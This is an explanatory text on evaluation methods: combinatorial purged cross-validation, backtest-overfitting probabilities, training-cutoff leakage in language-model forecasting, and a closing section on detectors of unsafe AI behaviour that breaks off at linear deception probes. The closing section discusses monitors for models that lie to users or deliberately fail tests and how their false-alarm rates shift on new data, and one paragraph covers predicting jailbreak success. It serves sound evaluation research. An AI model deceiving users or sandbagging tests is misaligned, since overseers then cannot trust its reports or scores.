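Walk-forward evaluation tests a model on each period once, in chronological order. This produces a single record of performance, which doesn't show how much the result depended on the rows each model happened to train on. The manual page *combinatorial_purged_cv*, from the financial software package fynance, says that in a single record a lucky path looks identical to a robust one. Short series make this worse because they can be cut into only a few blocks. Combinatorial schemes get more tests from the same blocks by holding out every possible set of them.

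### Leave-p-groups-out

The general form is *leave-p-groups-out*, which fits one model for each way of choosing p groups to hold out. With four hospitals and p = 2, there are six models, each trained on two hospitals and tested on the other two. Each hospital is tested three times, each time with a model trained on a different pair of hospitals. If accuracy on the fourth hospital is much higher whenever the third is in the training set, the two probably have something in common. Leave-one-hospital-out cannot show this because it tests each hospital only once, but it trains each model on three hospitals instead of two.

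The six results are not independent. If the accuracies from the earlier example (82%, 74%, 68% and 56%) stay the same whichever hospitals the model trains on, the six pairs average 78%, 75%, 71%, 69%, 65% and 62%. An evaluator who treats these averages as independent gets a 95% interval of 70 ± 6 points, compared with 70 ± 17 from the four hospitals. The extra precision is false because the six pairs come from the same four hospitals.

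### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

*Combinatorial purged cross-validation* (CPCV) applies the same idea to blocks of time. Marcos López de Prado described it in a 2018 textbook on machine learning in finance. Suppose the team from the previous section now has 1,200 daily rows whose labels still take ten days to resolve.

1. Cut the series into N contiguous blocks, here six blocks of 200 rows.
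2. Hold out k of them, here two.
3. Purge ten training rows on each side of every test block and embargo another 20 after it.
4. Train on the remaining rows and predict the held-out blocks.
5. Repeat for every other set of k blocks.
6. Join the predictions into *paths*, each with exactly one prediction for every row of the series.

If the team holds out blocks 2 and 5, for example, the model trains on 720 rows (1–190, 431–790 and 1031–1200). Other pairs leave up to 790 rows for training.

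The number of splits is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N,

$$\binom{N}{k}=\frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}.$$

Each split predicts k blocks, so together they produce $k\binom{N}{k}$ block predictions. A complete path uses N of these, one per block, so the number of paths is

$$\frac{k}{N}\binom{N}{k}=\binom{N-1}{k-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the number of splits that hold out a given block. This number is the same for every block, so the predictions always divide evenly into paths. Holding out six blocks two at a time gives 15 splits and five paths. Each table cell lists the two blocks left out of the training data for the model that makes the prediction.

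| Block predicted | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 | Path 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 5 | 1, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 5 | 2, 6 |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 5 | 3, 6 |
| 4 | 1, 4 | 2, 4 | 3, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| 5 | 1, 5 | 2, 5 | 3, 5 | 4, 5 | 5, 6 |
| 6 | 1, 6 | 2, 6 | 3, 6 | 4, 6 | 5, 6 |

Each of the 15 pairs appears twice, once for each block it holds out.

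The mean accuracy over the five paths equals the mean over the 30 cells, so the paths are unnecessary for estimating average accuracy. They matter for measures that depend on the order of events, such as a trading strategy's largest fall from an earlier peak. The assignment of models to paths is arbitrary. Shuffling the cells within each row gives about 25 billion different sets of five paths, which all have the same mean accuracy, but the spread across the five paths varies from set to set.

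A larger k gives more paths but leaves less training data.

| Blocks (N) | Held out (k) | Splits | Paths | Training share before purging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 83% |
| 6 | 2 | 15 | 5 | 67% |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 9 | 80% |
| 10 | 8 | 45 | 36 | 20% |

A team that relies on a package's defaults may not notice this choice. The fynance function holds out two blocks of six by default, while the version Delatte (2023) wrote for the skfolio package holds out eight of ten, so each model trains on a fifth of the data. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) used the skfolio setting to test a method of choosing investments, with 21-day purges and embargoes, and had about 3.5 years of training data per fit. Scores from such small training sets may be far too pessimistic for a model that will later train on all the data. Delatte's code also includes a function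 that searches for the N and k closest to a desired training size and number of paths, which is a better starting point than the default.

### What the spread between paths measures

It is tempting to treat five paths as five histories and to read their spread as a margin of error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading* (2022), which uses a combinatorial scheme to estimate overfitting, describes it as simulating a large number of market situations. But all the paths cover the same days. The score of path j can be written as

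$$S_j=\mu+H+F_j ,$$

where μ is the expected score, H is the luck of the one history that occurred, and $F_j$ is the effect of the particular training sets used in that path. H is the same for every path, so it drops out of the differences between them.

Suppose the model is so stable that all 15 fits make identical predictions, and 55% of these are right. The five paths then have the same accuracy, so their spread is zero. But even with 1,200 independent days, the standard error of that accuracy would be 1.4 percentage points, and overlapping labels would make it larger. The spread is a useful measure of sensitivity to the training data, but it leaves out uncertainty about how the model would do in another period.

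CPCV covers more market conditions than a single holdout does, and Li sees this coverage as its main benefit. But purged k-fold cross-validation already tests every row, so compared with that method, CPCV adds training sets without covering more conditions.

Most of the fits also use training data from after some of their test data. For any N and k, only the split that holds out the last k blocks has all its training data before its test data. In the example, that is one of 15 splits, and 24 of the 30 block predictions come from models trained on later rows. Purging and the embargo limit the resulting leakage if the series has a short memory, but they don't address drift.

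*Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) trains random forests with purged cross-validation and repeats some analyses with a chronological split to check that the order of training and test data does not affect the results. A textbook chapter, *Backtesting with Historical Market Data*, advises against k-fold tests of trading strategies altogether, because leakage is likely when training data do not precede test data.

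The chapter's alternative is to run many walk-forward tests on random parts of the data. In its example, each of 200 tests uses eight of ten stocks over a random two-year period between 2017 and 2020. The tests preserve time order, but any two share at least six stocks and usually many of the same days, so the spread of the 200 results is not a standard error either.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

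A *backtest* simulates how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. If a researcher tries thousands of strategies, the best backtest result may be due entirely to luck. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) proposes *combinatorially symmetric cross-validation* (CSCV), which checks whether strategies that perform best on one part of the historical data also do well on the rest.

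The method starts from a table with one row per day and one column per candidate, containing each candidate's daily profit or loss. The researcher cuts the rows into an even number of equal blocks, S, and goes through every way of choosing half of them. For each choice, the researcher finds the candidate with the best result on the chosen half and its rank r on the other half, counting from the worst. With c candidates, the relative rank is $\omega=r/(c+1)$, which Bailey and colleagues convert to

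$$\lambda=\ln\frac{\omega}{1-\omega}.$$

λ is negative when the winner falls below the median on the other half. The *probability of backtest overfitting* (PBO) is the share of halvings in which this happens.

Suppose four candidates have the following returns, in per cent, over four blocks. The figures are invented.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 6 |
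| Q | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| R | −2 | 6 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| U | 0 | −3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks from four.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner and return | Its return on the other two | Rank there (4 is best) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | P, 9 | −3 | 1 | −1.39 |
| A, C | Q, 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.41 |
| A, D | P, 8 | −2 | 1 | −1.39 |
| B, C | R, 7 | −3 | 1 | −1.39 |
| B, D | R, 5 | −1 | 1 | −1.39 |
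| C, D | U, 8 | −3 | 1 | −1.39 |

The winner falls below the median in five of six halvings, so the PBO is 83%. But over the full record the winner is Q, the steadiest candidate, which might well be a good choice. The PBO measures how reliable it is to pick the best performer from *half* the record, not the probability that the eventual winner is bad. Bailey and colleagues therefore advise using a record twice as long as the one the researcher will base the real choice on.

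They tested the method on simulated strategies and measured performance by the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, expressed per year. All but one of the strategies had a ratio of exactly zero over the whole record.

| Sharpe ratio of the remaining candidate | 100 candidates, 1,000 days | 200 candidates, 1,000 days | 100 candidates, 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
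| 0 | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.04 |

As expected, the PBO falls with more data and rises with more candidates. The values near 1 in the first row arise partly because the setup forces each strategy's return over the whole record to be zero, so any gain in one half must be a loss in the other. Without this constraint, the PBO for independent strategies with no skill would average 0.5, because winning on one half does not predict performance on the other. The threshold of 0.05 that Bailey and colleagues suggest for rejecting a model is therefore demanding.

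Another of their examples is closer to real use. They tested 8,800 trading rules, which varied in details such as the day of the month to buy, on 1,000 days of purely random prices. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. They then added a real monthly effect to new random prices and repeated the search, and the best rule had a ratio of 1.54. The Sharpe ratios were similar, but the PBO was 55% in the first case and 13% in the second.

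### How far can the PBO be trusted?

Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks, which give 12,870 halvings (the paper prints 12,780). They use the formula for independent draws to put the standard error of the PBO at less than half a percentage point. But the halvings are not independent, because they all recombine the same 16 blocks. For each halving, 64 others share seven of the eight blocks used for choosing. The half-point figure describes the precision of a count over halvings, and a different period of history could give a very different PBO.

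In *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties*, Koshiyama and Firoozye (2019) make the same objection about overlap. They also dispute the claim that the method preserves dependence over time, because a half made of blocks A and C joins days that were never adjacent. Bailey and colleagues accept that using many small blocks is unsuitable when performance is strongly autocorrelated. When they checked the method's accuracy, they found an average error of 2.1 points and a maximum of 9.9, nearly always on the cautious side, but the check used independent, normally distributed returns.

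A more serious limitation for evaluating trained models is that CSCV does no training and only recombines results the researcher already has. If those results come from days on which the models were trained, a model that memorised its data will rank first on both halves of every split, giving a PBO of zero. Leakage can have the same effect if it favours one candidate throughout, so a low PBO is evidence that the choice was not just lucky, but it is not evidence that the results are free of leakage. The table should therefore contain only predictions on held-out rows, for instance from a walk-forward test of each candidate.

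The list of candidates also has to include every real attempt and no filler. Leaving out failed attempts hides part of the search, and adding hopeless candidates makes the winner's rank look better. If all the candidates are equally good, the PBO will be high even though any of them would be a fine choice. The PBO stops being a check once a researcher adjusts the candidates to lower it, which is why Bailey and colleagues call this a gross misuse.

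### Does CPCV beat walk-forward evaluation?

The main comparison is *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* by Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024). They simulated markets with changing volatility, sudden jumps, short bursts of trend and regime switches, and compared k-fold, purged k-fold, walk-forward evaluation and CPCV. CPCV had the lowest PBO and the best results on the deflated Sharpe ratio, a measure that adjusts for the number of strategies tried. Walk-forward evaluation was the worst at preventing false discoveries.

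This is decent evidence that CPCV helps in choosing among strategies when market conditions recur. It is weaker evidence that CPCV estimates future performance well, because both measures concern the choice of a strategy, not the gap between its estimated and true performance. Simulated markets that switch among a fixed set of regimes also suit CPCV, since later data then contain the same regimes as earlier data, which would not happen under one-way drift. Cerqueira and colleagues did not include CPCV in their comparison, but on the real series that drifted, they found that repeated holdout ranked best. That method picks several random dates, and for each one trains on data before it and tests on data after it.

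Independent replications are hard to find. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison that favours CPCV but evaluates its own strategy with walk-forward testing, on the grounds that this is the industry standard for realistic simulation.

CPCV is most useful for comparing models on a stable series with a short memory. Suppose models A and B both average 55% over the five paths, but A's accuracies range from 54% to 56% and B's from 49% to 61%. B's accuracy depends much more on which rows it trains on, so a single run could have put it six points ahead of A or six behind. Whatever made this particular history easy or hard to predict affects both models and largely cancels when the team compares them path by path. If the team only needs an average score, purged 6-fold cross-validation gives one with six fits instead of 15 and at least 960 training rows instead of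 720. In either case, the chosen model still needs a final test on later data that played no part in the choice, as Li recommends.

### When each observation pairs two things

Combinatorial holdout can also mean something different when each observation combines two kinds of thing. For example, a chemist may record whether each of 20 drugs binds to each of 50 proteins, which gives 1,000 pairs. A random split of the pairs leaves almost every drug and protein in the training set, so a model can score well without learning anything about how drugs and proteins interact.

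Suppose half the drugs bind to 90% of proteins and the other half to 10%. A rule that ignores the protein and predicts each drug's usual result will be right 90% of the time for drugs in the training data, but no better than chance for new drugs.

To separate these cases, the evaluator can hold out four drugs and ten proteins. That leaves 640 pairs whose drug and protein are both available for training. The evaluator holds out 64 of these pairs at random and trains on the other 576. Fitting the model once then gives four scores, each for a different claim. The percentages are the expected accuracy of the rule that ignores proteins.

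| | Protein in the training data | New protein |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug in the training data** | Filling gaps in the existing table: 64 pairs, 90% | Known drugs on a new protein: 160 pairs, 90% |
| **New drug** | A new drug on known proteins: 160 pairs, 50% | A new drug on a new protein: 40 pairs, 50% |

Holding out proteins alone would not have exposed the rule, because a test that holds out only one side of each pair cannot detect shortcuts that depend on recognising the other side.

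The same table applies to a system that predicts whether an attack, such as a prompt designed to bypass safety training, will succeed against a given language model. A developer about to release a new model needs to hold out models, and one defending an existing model against new attacks needs to hold out attacks. Only the bottom-right cell measures how well the system predicts the success of new attacks on a new model. Reworded versions of one attack belong on the same side of the split, as do models fine-tuned from the same original.

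The cell in which both the drug and the protein are new has the least evidence, since its 40 pairs involve only four drugs and ten proteins. The evaluator can divide the drugs and the proteins into five folds each and run all 25 combinations, so that each of the 1,000 pairs is tested once with both members new. Each fit can train on 640 pairs. The result still rests on 20 drugs, and testing them against another 500 proteins would add little evidence about performance on a new drug.

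## Does a training cutoff date give a clean test of a language model?

Every split described so far requires the evaluator to choose the model's training data. Someone testing a commercial language model seldom can, because the developer has already trained it on a large part of the web and rarely discloses which pages it used. Developers usually state a training cutoff, the supposed date of the newest training data, so evaluators use anything newer as test data. This split by date amounts to a single step of walk-forward evaluation.

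LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, records the release date of each of its 1,055 contest problems, so an evaluator can restrict a test to problems released after a model's training cutoff. ForecastBench tests models on questions about future events and scores the answers once the events have happened.

Waiting for events to resolve can take months or years, so researchers also run backtests, in which they ask a model to forecast events that have already resolved, as if it were some earlier date. For example, an evaluator might ask a model with a cutoff of December 2025 to imagine that it is January 2025 and predict whether a country will enter a recession that year. The evaluator can score the answer immediately, but the training data may reveal the outcome. News reports from later in 2025 would be enough, even if the question itself isn't in the training data.

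### How backtests leak

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes three routes of leakage, one of which is the choice of questions. Suppose a forecasting site asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 can include this question because she died in 2022. If she were still alive, the question would have no answer until she turned 100 in 2026, and the researcher would leave it out. A model that can tell it is being tested in 2025 can therefore answer "no" without forecasting anything.

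At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the evaluator could by now have confirmed every possible answer. Questions written afterwards from news articles have a related problem, because news mostly reports things that happened. On one such set, a small classifier built on a 2021 model chose the correct answer from four options up to 80% of the time without seeing any news.

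Leakage can also come from web searches. Many forecasting systems use them, and evaluators limit the results to pages dated before the forecast. But websites update pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using what later became important. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

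In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) measured how much models' predictions relied on information from after the forecast date. They used 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models tested. They split each model's explanation into single claims, checked when each claim became public, and weighted it by its effect on the prediction. When the models used date-filtered search, claims from after the forecast date accounted for 16.7% to 18.5% of the total weight. Without search, such claims accounted for at most 0.6%, mostly from invented facts.

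The third route is the cutoff date itself. Developers publish it to tell users where a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and it may not account for human feedback collected later. GPT-4o has a stated cutoff of October 2023, but it correctly gave the date of a November 2023 meeting when the prompt stated a later cutoff. Paleka and colleagues concede that the model may have guessed the date from earlier reports. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The release date is a safer limit, provided the developer doesn't change the model or its standing instructions afterwards.

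### Why recency looks like leakage

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the older questions, the evaluator suspects that it has memorised the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can produce both false positives and false negatives.

Five flagship models each answered between 332 and 767 ForecastBench questions, all resolving at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. Each model's questions were split at the median date and the two halves compared, as the usual check would do. The score was the crowd forecast's squared error minus the model's. Squared error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so always answering 50% gives 0.25. Four of the five models scored significantly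 better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. The models could not have memorised any of the outcomes, so all four results were false alarms.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to *recency*. Training data that ends in December covers more of the background to a question from January than to one from the following autumn. This advantage is legitimate, but it fades with time since the cutoff. Leakage also favours older questions, because the model can only have memorised outcomes from before the cutoff. The kinds of questions might also have changed over time and contributed to the gaps, which would be another reason to distrust the check.

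More questions do not solve the problem. Let $m$ be the average error observed on questions from before the cutoff, $m_0$ the error the model would make with legitimate knowledge alone, and $L$ the reduction due to leakage. Then

$$m = m_0 - L .$$

Suppose the average error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. Recency may explain the whole difference, with no leakage. Or the error without leakage may be 0.20 on both sides, and leakage lowered the earlier error by 0.05. If the older questions were harder, their error without leakage might have been 0.30, and leakage lowered it by 0.15. Zhang and Stadie prove that, without further assumptions, every value of the leakage $L$ from 0 to $1-m$ fits the scores equally well, where $m$ is the error before the cutoff. Here the upper limit is 0.85. Equal scores on both sides don't show that a model is free of leakage either, because leakage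 may have hidden a difference in difficulty.

### What a partial memory is worth

A model doesn't have to remember an outcome perfectly to gain from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage moves the honest forecast $P_{\mathrm{hon}}$ part of the way towards the outcome $Y$:

$$P=(1-w)\,P_{\mathrm{hon}}+wY .$$

The weight $w$ is 0 for no leakage and 1 for complete memorisation. The remaining error is $(1-w)(P_{\mathrm{hon}}-Y)$. If $b_0$ is the honest squared error, the leaked forecast has a squared error of $(1-w)^2b_0$, so leakage reduces it by

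$$b_0-(1-w)^2b_0=b_0\,w(2-w).$$

If a model forecasts a 40% chance of an event without remembering the outcome, and the event happened, its squared error is 0.36. Putting a weight of $w=0.5$ on the remembered outcome raises the forecast to 70% and lowers the squared error to 0.09. This reduction of 0.27 is 75% of what complete memorisation would achieve, since $w(2-w) = 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.75$. With $w=0.3$, the figure is 51%.

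The gain from leakage also depends on how wrong the forecast would have been without it. If the model would have given 90% to an event that happened, the squared error would have been 0.01, so remembering the outcome can reduce the error by at most 0.01. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on outcomes that were surprising at the time but widely reported afterwards. The factor $w(2-w)$ applies only to squared error. For the share of programming problems solved, the gain is proportional to $w$.

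### Finding leakage with outside information

Scores alone cannot separate recency from leakage, but two kinds of additional information can.

The first is a reliable cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. If $g$ is the time from the cutoff to the day a question resolves, leakage at the cutoff appears as a jump in the error:

$$J=\lim_{g\downarrow 0}m(g)-\lim_{g\uparrow 0}m(g).$$

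Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, where leakage may be unusually small because little had been written online about the latest outcomes. Some later outcomes may also have been practically certain before the cutoff, which shrinks the jump further.

The second is a control model that has not seen the outcomes. The evaluator compares how much each model's error changes across the cutoff, a method called *difference-in-differences*. In the example above, the target model's error rises from 0.15 to 0.20. If the control's error rises from 0.19 to 0.22 on the same questions, recency accounts for 0.03 of the target's increase and leakage for the other 0.02. Correcting for leakage raises the target's error before the cutoff from 0.15 to 0.17.

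The control may be better or worse than the target overall, but its performance without leakage must change by the same amount as the target's. Using a weak model that gains little from recent knowledge will overestimate the leakage. Finding a suitable control is difficult because a model with a much earlier cutoff is more certain to be free of leakage, but its knowledge is less likely to fade at the same rate as the target's.

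### Tests with planted leakage

To test these methods where they knew the answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on 95 million tokens of text each. The text included invented news documents about forecasting questions. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's covered the same topics without them, so both copies gained recent knowledge but only one could memorise answers. For each of 988 questions, the researchers randomly chose to include 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 of these documents.

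On questions with no documents, the two copies performed almost equally. One document reduced the squared error by about 0.01, 16 by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the reduction was 0.010 for the fifth of questions with the lowest honest error and 0.128 for the fifth with the highest. The formula predicted the reduction within the margin of error in seven of ten comparisons. It overestimated the reduction most on the hardest questions, where the model used the leaked information less.

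The jump method measured a difference of 0.052 at the planted cutoff in the copy that had seen the outcomes and 0.012 in the copy that had not. But seeing the outcomes reduced the error per question by only 0.024 on average. The jump was larger partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the copy that saw them started to favour "no" and scored worse after the cutoff. A jump is therefore evidence of leakage but a poor estimate of how much leakage inflated each score.

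These results come from one model and a short period of extra training. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed a study that inserted benchmark documents during a model's original training. Inserting sixteen copies raised accuracy by about 21 points, so the effect is not limited to extra training.

### What the tests found in recent models

| Comparison | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at the cutoff, forecasting questions, against other developers' models | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | −0.051 to +0.034, none significant |
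| Change across July 2025, forecasting questions, against a matched control | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and four others | None significantly positive |
| Jump at the cutoff, forecasting questions, against archived forecasts | GPT-5.5 | +0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) |
| Jump at the cutoff, share of LiveCodeBench problems solved | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.090 and +0.095, both significant |

The programming results are a useful check because there was other evidence of leakage for that benchmark and period. Each model showed a significant jump at its own cutoff and at none of the other dates tested.

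The null results on forecasting questions are much less informative. The comparisons with other developers' models could reliably detect only jumps of at least 0.05 to 0.11, and the planted leakage produced a jump of 0.052, so leakage on that scale could easily have gone undetected. For Qwen3.5, July 2025 may also fall inside the training period, and equal leakage on both sides of that date would produce no jump.

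GPT-5.5 was the exception. Zhang and Stadie compared its answers with forecasts that two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, had made before the events happened. GPT-5.5's advantage was 0.078 larger on questions that resolved before its December 2025 cutoff than on later ones. That jump was bigger than any at dates with no cutoff, where the largest was 0.048, but one side of the comparison had only 60 questions. When GPT-5.5 was compared with other developers' models, the jump was 0.034, which was not significant. The result is fairly good evidence of some leakage, but it does not show that GPT-5.5's forecasting scores in general are inflated by 0.078.

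### Asking for the outcome without the evidence

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) developed a test that works on questions from before the cutoff, described in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They give the model a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may also answer "unknown". The combined probability it gives to "up" and "down", here called K, measures how strongly it seems to recall the outcome.

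In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the name, symbol and date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned "up" a probability of about 99.99%. A correct forecast from the loan announcement in a backtest is therefore weak evidence of the model's ability to interpret news.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. Llama-3.3-70B rated each as good, neutral or bad for the share price, coded as F = 1, 0 or −1. The researchers then fitted a regression of the form

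$$\text{next-day return}=\varphi F+\eta K+\delta FK+\text{company and date effects}.$$

If recall improves the forecasts, F should predict returns better when K is high, so δ should be positive. The estimates were φ = 0.141 and δ = 0.162, in percentage points of return, with a t-statistic of 3.64 for δ. A rating one step higher therefore went with a return 0.14 points higher when K was 0 and 0.30 points higher when K was 1. When K rose by one standard deviation, the rating's effect grew by 0.067 points, about 32% of its average effect. The corresponding increase was 12% for forecasts of companies' capital spending from earnings calls.

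The model's recalled direction also predicted returns without any headline, but only where K was above its median. This is direct evidence that the model remembered some outcomes. The evidence that these memories improved its headline forecasts is weaker, because widely reported events may be both easier to remember and easier to forecast from a headline, which would also make δ positive.

Gao and colleagues report that δ was no longer significant after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023. But K was almost zero for every headline after that date, so the regression could hardly have estimated δ. The headline ratings still predicted returns in 2024, which is better evidence that the forecasts did not depend entirely on memory.

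K may also partly measure overconfidence. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about US share prices, economic statistics and interest-rate decisions. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to about chance after mid-2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff, but it kept choosing answers marked "I know this value" until early 2023. It may still recall days as dramatic as Kodak's. A stated cutoff therefore does not show when a model's usable knowledge ends, and that date may differ between kinds of fact.

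### Can a model ignore what it knows?

Many backtests tell the model to answer as if it were an earlier date. Qian and colleagues tested this instruction with multiple-choice questions where guessing would score about 27%. Without a date, GPT-5 marked 39% of its answers as already known, and its accuracy was 76%. With the instruction, it marked only 1% as already known, but its accuracy was still 75%. For example, when told the date was 31 December 2020, it selected the correct closing price of Intel shares for the end of January 2021, $55.51, and marked the answer as a prediction.

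Excluding the facts a model labels as known does not remove contamination from the backtest either. GPT-5 was 75% accurate on facts from its knowledge period that it labelled as unknown, compared with 33% on facts from after that period.

To follow such an instruction, a model must also be able to tell earlier events from later ones. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025) asked models to sort events whose dates they had already given correctly. GPT-4.1 put five events in exactly the right order 45% of the time, but never did so with twenty. With medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5 sorted lists of every tested length perfectly. Since GPT-5 still used later knowledge in the tests by Qian and colleagues, difficulty ordering events is probably not the main obstacle for newer models.

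Zhang and colleagues report less leakage with such instructions. On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, later information carried only 1.0% to 5.2% of the weight in the models' explanations. Date-filtered search raised this to 4.7% to 13.1%. A system that checked each claim and removed those from after the forecast date then lowered it to 0.8% to 1.8%, but worsened scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points on an accuracy measure based on squared error. This method examines only a model's written explanation, though, and the Intel example suggests that a model can use a remembered price without saying so.

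### Models trained only on dated text

A safer approach is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. If the dates are correct, the model cannot have memorised later outcomes. Qian and colleagues tested eleven model versions from three families, TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT and DatedGPT, with cutoffs from 2014 to 2022. The models' accuracy was between 25% and 29% on facts from both before and after their cutoffs, about the same as guessing.

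These models have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and apparently remember too little of this kind of information for the test to reveal a cutoff, so the result doesn't show whether they are clean. Gao and colleagues cite a larger model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of dated text. But even if a strong dated model replaced the commercial one, its backtest would not show how much the commercial model's score was inflated.

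### Clean questions are few and related

A model cannot have memorised the outcomes of questions that resolve after its cutoff and release, though a search tool could still give it later information. But there may not be many such questions. Paleka and colleagues show that developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster, so an evaluator who wants results while a model is still in use has fewer months of questions to choose from. These questions also cover short periods, so results on them are weak evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

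Counting questions can also overstate the amount of evidence. In a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, 3,220 come from one database of armed conflicts and follow two templates. Questions with different wording may still depend on the same news. Before the 2024 US election, for example, many questions about policy in 2025 depended on who would win. A model that guessed the winner correctly could do well on all of them.

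Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a hidden coin toss. Every question has a two-thirds chance of resolving "yes" if the coin lands one way, and a one-third chance if it lands the other way. The table shows the expected logarithmic score per question, where values closer to zero are better.

| Forecast on every question | Coin favours "yes" | Coin favours "no" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
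| 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

Forecasting 50% scores best on average, but whichever way the coin lands, one of the other two forecasts is expected to beat it. So if an evaluator compares many models, the winner may be one that made a lucky bet on a shared event. Adding more questions about the same event makes this more likely, because it reduces the other random variation in the scores. It is unclear whether current models bet in this way.

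Testing over several separate periods helps if each has its own forecast date as well as its own outcomes. If every forecast starts from September 2024, questions resolving in early and late 2025 still depend on the same election. Zhang and Stadie account for some of this dependence by grouping questions from the same source and month when they calculate their intervals. But one election can affect questions from every source for many months, so the intervals may still be too narrow.

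## Do detectors of unsafe behaviour work beyond their own dataset?

Some developers monitor a language model with a second system that flags unsafe behaviour, such as lying to a user or deliberately failing a test. Evaluating such a detector requires labelled examples of the behaviour. Real examples are rare, so researchers usually write a few scenarios or templates, run one or more models through them many times and label the responses. A thousand transcripts may then come from only five scenarios. A random split puts transcripts from every scenario in both the training and test sets, so the detector can score well by learning whatever happens to distinguish safe from unsafe responses in those five scenarios.

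In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in their own benchmark for detecting failures of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one part of the benchmark, a detector must identify which of an agent's tools are not needed for its task. In one of the six data sources, a script had listed the needed tool first in all 340 records, with the unneeded ones after it. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest therefore gets a perfect score of 1 on F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms. The same rule scored 0.45 and 0.11 on two other sources. A random split of the first source could not have exposed the problem, because every record follows the same template.

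### Holding out whole datasets

The earlier rule of holding out the highest level that will be new in use applies here too. *Leave-one-dataset-out* testing holds out each dataset in turn and tests the detector on it. *Leave-one-family-out* testing holds out all datasets that share a source, such as a scenario, a set of original videos or the model that wrote the responses. Holding out the whole family matters because two datasets with different names may be versions of one collection.

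The held-out data can still influence the result after training. Many studies report only the AUC, which depends on how a detector ranks cases, but a detector in use also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for honest responses and 2 for deceptive ones. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of the honest responses and 64% of the deceptive ones. If every score is one point higher in a new dataset, the AUC stays at 0.92, but the same threshold flags 26% of the honest responses.

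An evaluator who sees this could raise the threshold to 2.64 and report a false-alarm rate of 5% again. That rate would apply to a detector adjusted using labelled examples from the new setting, so it would support a weaker claim than that the detector works in new settings without adjustment. If users will have such examples, the evaluator can set the threshold on one part of the new dataset and measure performance on another. Choosing features, or the best of several detectors, by their scores on the held-out dataset weakens the claim in the same way.

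In one of CatchBench's diagnostic tests, the researchers insert a fault into each of 82 recorded runs, then set the threshold so that about 5% of the unaltered runs trigger an alarm. Someone monitoring a new run has no clean copy of it, so the false-alarm rate in use could be quite different.

### Deception probes on new kinds of deception

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called *activations*, often several thousand of them. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses these numbers as features. If h is the list of activations averaged over a response, the probe estimates the probability of deception as

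$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}} .$$

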